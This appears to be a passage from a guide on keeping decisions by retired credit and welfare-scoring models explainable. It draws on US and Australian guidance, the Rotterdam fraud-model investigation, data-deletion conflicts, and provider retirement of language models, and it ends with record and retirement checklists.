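
On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that Bhatt and colleagues described in 2019. The replacement, announced in the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), still covers conceptual soundness, monitoring and the analysis of outcomes, but it gives banks more freedom to decide what suits their size and risks.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, emphasises in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

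The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. If the lender replaced its formula with a language model, the guidance would not cover the new system, even though that system is harder to explain. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic, so it might not cover the two-feature formula either. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, which may lead to further guidance.

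This guidance is meant to protect banks from bad models. The OCC's outline covers development, use, validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside suppliers, but has no separate heading for retirement or for explanations to customers. A bank could follow the guidance and still have no plan for answering questions about a model it switched off last year. For consumer loans, the bank would need such a plan for at least 25 months because of Regulation B.

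### Australia's rules for switching a system off

Australia has the most direct rules on retirement, but they bind government agencies and not private lenders. They belong to a technical standard from 2025, in which three statements cover the planning, delivery and documentation of a shutdown. Under *Statement 40*, an agency must do three things before it shuts down a system:

1. Decide which parts to shut down, disable or reuse, record the reason, and comply with the rules on government records created with AI.
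2. Analyse how the shutdown will affect its operations, the people involved and its legal duties, including anything that depends on the system.
3. Tell affected parties when and why the system will close, respond to their concerns, and help them find an alternative.

The agency should also consider reviewing the system's successes and failures to help later projects. The record-keeping duty in Statement 41 then applies at shutdown. The Australian Government gives safety as one reason for this structure, because a careless shutdown can lead to unauthorised access or a data breach.

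An agency that follows these steps has to consider its records while the system and its staff are still in place. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent step. However, *Statement 40* does not set a retention period for records, since Australia has separate rules for that, or require an agency to test whether it could still explain an old decision.

It lists employees, partners and users as the parties to notify. Someone who was refused a benefit with the system's help the year before may be none of these, so she might not hear about the shutdown. An agency could write to people with recent refusals a few months before the shutdown, while its staff can still run the model and answer their questions.

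## Can a past decision still be explained after the model is retired?

A lender that wants to explain its decisions after a model is retired can either compute and store an explanation when it makes each decision, or store everything needed to compute one later. The law requires companies to keep some records for fixed periods, but a lender that keeps only those may still be unable to answer an applicant who asks after the model is retired.

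### Storing the explanation or the means to compute it

Explanations take little space to store, but computing them can take a long time. An attribution for 20 features is 20 numbers, or 160 bytes at 8 bytes each, so a million attributions fit into 160 megabytes. At 21 seconds for each sampled SHAP explanation, computing a million takes 243 days of machine time. If only one applicant in a hundred ever asks for an explanation, computing them on request takes about two and a half days.

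A stored explanation remains readable when nobody can run the model, but it covers only the question someone had in mind when it was produced. If the refused applicant's file contains "income −2, missed payments −4.5", she cannot tell from those numbers whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval, and nobody can check whether the software made a mistake. If every part of the calculation has survived, the lender can run the model to answer new questions.

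For simple rules, recomputation needs only a sheet of paper. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reproduces the formula behind a risk profile for students suspected of receiving the wrong grant:

$$\text{risk score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3)$$

*R*₁ depends on the type of education, *R*₂ on age and distance from the parents' home, and *R*₃ on age. Suppose *R*₂ and *R*₃ add up to 70. A student in higher professional education (factor 1.0) scores 70, which is high risk, and a student at the lowest vocational levels (factor 1.2) scores 84, which is very high risk. Anyone with the tables can repeat this calculation decades later, but for some scores they also need to know how the authority rounded. The high-risk band ends at 79 and the next begins at 80, so a student with a sum of 66 and a factor of 1.2 scores 79.2 and falls between them.

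### What recomputation needs

The lender's formula is about as simple, but there is more to keep because of the software around it. The applicant earned 40,000, had missed two payments, and scored 2 but needed 5.

| Missing item | What can go wrong | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Input as processed | Her file now shows one missed payment after a correction, so the formula approves her | Yes, because she was refused |
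| Model weights | A retrained model with a weight of 1.8 on income gives her 1.2 | Only if the lender stored the original score |
| Preprocessing code | The file holds 40,000 where the formula expects 4, and she scores 79,994 | Yes, but not if the lost code did something subtler, such as filling a blank with an average |
| Background data | The score is still 2, but income's contribution can change from −2 to +2 | No |
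| Explainer version and settings | If the lender also records reminder letters, observational SHAP gives missed payments −2.25 instead of −4.5 | No |
| Random seed | Sampled contributions move slightly, and two nearly tied reasons change places | No |
| Software environment | The model file does not open, or a score of exactly 5 comes out as 4.9999999 and an approval becomes a refusal | Yes if the file fails, rarely otherwise |
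| Threshold | Nobody can tell whether a score of 2 meant refusal | Yes |

The silent failures are the most dangerous, because the lender would send out a wrong explanation believing it was correct. Comparing the recomputed score with a stored one catches errors in the input, the weights and the preprocessing, but not in the background data, because the baseline and contributions add up to the same score whatever background data is used. The lender therefore has to store the baseline as well.

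The file should also record what the contribution compares. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers applicants who use much of their available credit. For the same applicant and model, credit use may account for a large part of the score disadvantage but add little information about default once the lender knows the applicant's payment history and recent credit inquiries. If the file gives only "the contribution of credit use", a later reader can't tell which of the two it refers to.

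Some explanation methods need details that a saved model may lack. ExIFFI, the method Ozechi used on fraud data, needs the number of training cases at each split. If an archive kept the splits without those counts, an analyst could follow a transaction through the trees but not explain its score. Ozechi concludes that an explanation belongs to the model that produced it, which is a good reason to file both under the same version number.

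### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The best-documented attempt to explain a retired model concerns a machine learning model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. The city investigated many of those with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture developed the system, and the city took it over in 2018. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model itself.

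The technical account comes from Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The model processed 315 inputs with 500 decision trees, each asking up to nine questions, and combined their results into a score between 0 and 1. The investigators worked with these files:

| File | How they got it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Information request | Finding over 130 rules linking the inputs, for instance that a parent has at least one child |
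| List and descriptions of variables | Information requests | Working out what most inputs meant |
| Performance evaluations | Information request | Learning that the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection |
| Trained model | Months of negotiation | Scoring any real or invented person |
| Training data on 12,707 people, without the fraud findings | By accident | Comparing the scores of real groups |

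The city had refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The charts' source code contained the underlying rows, though without names, phone numbers or postcodes.

Braun and colleagues isolated the effect of one characteristic by copying the whole dataset, changing that characteristic for everyone and scoring each copy. Women came out 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the high-risk threshold. When they set everyone's Dutch to poor, 2.22 times as many people exceeded the threshold as when they set it to good. When they combined characteristics, the model flagged more than five times as many people with everyone changed into a migrant mother as with everyone changed into a single Dutch man.

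The method separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data. Changing every record to describe a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Much of the difference therefore came from other things that parents had in common, which stored scores alone could not have shown.

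The training data also helped to explain why the model had learned certain patterns. Age mattered most, and younger people scored higher. But the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the model had learned its harshest rule from very few examples. Someone with only the weights could have found the rule but couldn't have known how few examples were behind it.

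### Two people who looked up their scores

*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), a copy of one of the WIRED stories, describes two residents' experiences that show what each strategy can achieve.

A man the story calls Oran came under investigation in 2018. He later asked the city for his risk scores and the data behind them. After five months, in April 2021, he received his scores for 2018 and 2019. They put him among the top 15% of recipients, partly because of his postcode, a history of depression and social workers' assessments. But his file also showed that the city had picked him as part of a check on single men, not because of the model. Only the record of how the city chose him could explain the investigation, since even a perfect explanation of his score would have given the wrong reason for it.

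No explanation was stored for Pepita Ceelie, whom the model selected in 2021. She typed her details into a reconstruction of the system that started from a person with average values. The score began at 0.3483 and rose to 0.4174 when she entered that she had no plan for finding work. It fell to 0.3891 when she entered her 20 years at the same address, then rose back above 0.4 when she entered that she lived outside central Rotterdam. Changing the gender to female raised it to 0.5123, and after further details it ended at 0.643.

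This explanation is vivid but has two weaknesses. She entered what she knew about herself in 2023, which may differ from what the city had on file in 2021. Any input she did not change stayed at the average. The size of each step also depends on the order in which she changed the inputs. Changing the gender added about 0.1 at that point in her sequence, whereas Braun and colleagues found an average effect of almost 0.02 across the dataset.

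A complete calculation isn't necessarily understandable. A developer built a public interface to the model and describes it in *rotterdam risk scores*. The interface runs the original model in R and can print every condition a person meets on the way through the decision trees. One printed example lists well over a hundred conditions, joined by the word "because", before giving a score of 0.6661. One of them, "Gender is False", means nothing without a description of how the city coded gender. The printout reproduces the calculation exactly, but it would be almost useless in a letter explaining a decision.

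### What the Rotterdam files could not settle

The city withheld the fraud findings for the people in the training data, so the investigators could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had committed fraud more often. They also did not know which people the city had investigated at random. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample, so the selection of cases clearly affected the training data.

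The cut-off was uncertain too. Rotterdam investigated people by their place in a ranking, so a person's selection depended on everyone else's scores that year. The investigators did not have a real year's ranking, so they simulated 30,000 scores from the average and spread the city had given them and placed their invented people on that list. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that changing a typical man's sex to female would move him 4,542 places closer to an investigation, a figure that looks more exact than the method allows. The cut-off also affects the main results. When everyone was changed into a migrant mother, about 26% exceeded the threshold taken from the training data, but nearly 50% exceeded the estimated real one.

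They had only the model for 2020 and 2021, although the city retrained it every year. About 70% of that model's variables were the same as in the 2017–2018 version, which is enough to suspect similar behaviour but not to recompute Oran's score for 2018.

Old code can also mislead a later auditor, who might take a test in the code as evidence that it was run. Rotterdam's code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among high scorers. The city told the investigators that it had not run this test, though it had run similar ones. An archive therefore needs dated test results as well as the code.

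Even basic facts about the retirement are hard to establish from public accounts. Braun and colleagues put the suspension in mid-2021, while Pulitzer Center puts it in late 2021. One account attributes the suspension to bias that the city itself found and could not remove, and another attributes it to outside auditors. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) say the system was first used in 2018, not 2017. A person investigated near either end of the period could reasonably wonder whether the system was in use at the time. A one-page retirement report with dates and reasons would have resolved that doubt.

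### A language code that nobody could explain

One input was a numeric code for the language a person spoke, covering 265 languages. About half of the people in the data had code 0, and Braun and colleagues found them over-represented among the high scores. When the reporters asked what 0 meant, the city's director of income said the city did not know.

The model, the data and the code had all survived, but an analyst still could not fully explain this part of the score. The analyst could calculate exactly how much the 0 had added for a particular person, but could not tell what the 0 meant. It might have meant that a caseworker left the field blank, that nobody had asked, or something else, and each would give the person a different ground for complaint. The only missing record was the line in a list of codes that defined the 0. Recomputing the score cannot recover that definition, because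 the calculation uses only the number.

An archive needs the original input as well as the processed one, as caseworkers' comments show. According to the Pulitzer Center, the system turned any comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". Someone who found only the comment would assume that praise had helped, while someone who found only the 1 would not know whether the comment was praise or criticism.

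Sometimes only the people who built a system can still explain how it worked. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes an older Dutch fraud scorecard that was phased out nationally in 2020, although some municipalities had continued to use it. Reporters traced its original developers to confirm that it used the same calculations as another tool. This worked because the developers were available and willing to talk, which an organisation cannot count on.

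Even when the files are kept, the public may also be unable to see them. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to grant this level of access. The investigation took two years, which is longer than most people who question a decision can spend on it. The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that the people affected could begin to understand the system only because the journalists had obtained the training data, the model and the code.

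### Explanation against deletion

Saeed and Omlin describe a requirement to keep training data while a system is in use. This requirement conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. Explaining a decision to one person might also require reviewing many other people's records without their consent, and they say it is difficult to find a lawful way to do this.

How serious the conflict is depends on the question. An analyst can explain why the lender's formula gave an applicant a 2 without the training data, using only the weights, her two inputs and the two background averages. The analyst would need the training data to find out why the model learned to penalise missed payments so heavily, or which past borrowers influenced the result. Saeed and Omlin's requirement is therefore too strict for the first kind of explanation and about right for the second.

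Keeping the model without the data is a sensible compromise, but it has limits. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* warns that a model's parameters can retain information about individuals, especially if it has overfitted. It recommends protecting an archived model as carefully as raw personal data, with restricted access, encryption and eventual deletion, unless the organisation has thoroughly checked it for privacy. If the organisation alters the archived model to remove one person's influence, it no longer has the model that made the decisions.

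Synthetic data can stand in for some of the deleted records. Braun and colleagues trained a program to generate artificial people resembling those in the Rotterdam data. They had to discard 137 rows that broke one of the rules linking the inputs. The synthetic data did not match the real data perfectly, but most of their tests gave similar results on both, so they could plan to delete the real data after publication and still let others repeat the work. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) later used the synthetic data and the published scripts to test ways of reducing bias. Without verified fraud findings, Versluis could study differences between groups but not accuracy, and did not try to reconstruct the exact model.

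Whoever prepares such a substitute should check what is inside it. Rotterdam meant to send charts in place of personal data and sent both.

A deletion request from the applicant herself can destroy the evidence for her own complaint. The lender should tell her this and offer the explanation before deleting her record. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* similarly advises checking for outstanding requests before deleting anything. It also describes cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. If the lender encrypts each applicant's record with a separate key, it can erase one person's record, including the backup copies, without affecting anyone else's.

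### How a few deletions can undo advice

Deleting training records can also affect people whose own records remain, if the lender retrains the model without the deleted ones. In *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, Pawelczyk, Leemann and colleagues (2023) found that removing as few as two training records could invalidate up to 95% of the recourse that common methods had recommended.

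The number is less surprising because such advice usually leaves people exactly at the threshold. If two deletions lower the weight on income from 2 to 1.99, an applicant who has raised her income to the recommended 55,000 scores 1.99 × 5.5 − 6 = 4.945, just below the threshold of 5, and the lender refuses her. Everyone else who followed advice to earn just enough also fails. If the weight had risen to 2.01, they would all have passed.

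The 95% is a worst case, since the researchers searched for the records whose removal would do the most damage. Ordinary deletion requests would usually do less damage, particularly with a large dataset, but the lender does not choose who makes them.

In the same year, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju proposed a remedy in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten*. Their method generates advice that stays valid after a limited number of deletions, and they prove that it works for linear models and some others. As with ROAR's safety margins, applicants may have to change more than the current model requires. A lender can avoid this by honouring the original advice for a fixed period, but only if it may lawfully keep the old model.

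### When a provider retires the model

A lender that rents a language model has no model file to archive. Once the provider retires the model and stops answering requests for it, the lender can no longer repeat a decision or test a possible cause. It has only what it stored: the full prompt with its standing instructions, the settings, the records the system retrieved, the output and any visible reasoning.

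In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its policy at the time was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring such a model. Preserving the weights prevents an irreversible loss and would let the company reopen an old model for research or an investigation. But an applicant, her lawyer or the lender would still have to persuade Anthropic to run the model, because the commitment gives them no right to have it run. The commitment also doesn't cover the period after the company closes, when an outside archive would be most useful.

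The METR investigators who examined the Hugging Face break-in worked inside OpenAI, but even they could not run experiments on the deactivated model. An outsider trying to explain a decision years later would be in a weaker position.

Preserved weights are only part of the lender's system. To rerun the decision, the provider would also need the lender's instructions, the retrieved records, the original settings and perhaps the software that served the model. A single rerun would prove little, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If 30 runs on the stored application led to 28 refusals, and 30 runs with the employment gap removed led to three, the lender would have reasonable evidence that the gap had caused the original refusal.

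During the notice period, the lender can list every open dispute and recent refusal, rerun those cases with one suspected cause removed at a time, and store the counts. This will not help with a later complaint about a cause nobody tested. A lender that expects such complaints could use a model with downloadable weights and keep its own copy. It would have to run that copy itself, because a provider may serve a modified version under the same name.

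### A minimal record and a retirement checklist

For consequential decisions, combining both strategies works best. The lender stores a short explanation with each decision and keeps one working copy of each model version for as long as people can dispute its decisions. The first table lists what to store for every decision.

| Stored with each decision | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original input, processed input and date | Did the system have the right facts about me? |
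| Model version | Which model scored me? |
| Score and the threshold or cut-off that day | How close was I to a different decision? |
| Main contributions, baseline and comparison group | What counted against me, and compared with whom? |
| Explanation method, version, settings and seed | Can somebody else get the same explanation? |
| How the case was selected and what staff did | Did the model decide this, or a person? |
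| Letter sent, with any advice and its expiry date | What did you tell me, and does it still apply? |

For a language model, the processed input includes the prompt and retrieved records, and the action log replaces the contributions. The second table is for the months before a system is retired.

| Before retirement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Package each model version with its preprocessing code and software, then reproduce a few hundred stored scores and explanations on a clean machine | Can we still run it? |
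| Write down what every field and code means, and have someone outside the team read the list | What does a 0 mean? |
| Keep the background data, or averages or synthetic data tested against it | Can we still explain a contribution? |
| File dated results of accuracy and fairness tests | Did anyone check how the model treated people like me? |
| Record the dates of use and the reason for closing | Was the system in use when you decided my case, and why did you stop? |
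| Answer open requests and rerun disputed cases, especially on a rented model | Will the shutdown destroy my evidence? |
| Find other offices or organisations that still use the system | Has it really stopped? |
| Log what staff delete, when and on whose authority | Is my record gone, or has somebody lost it? |
| Name a person to hold the archive and a date for destroying it | Whom do I ask, and until when? |
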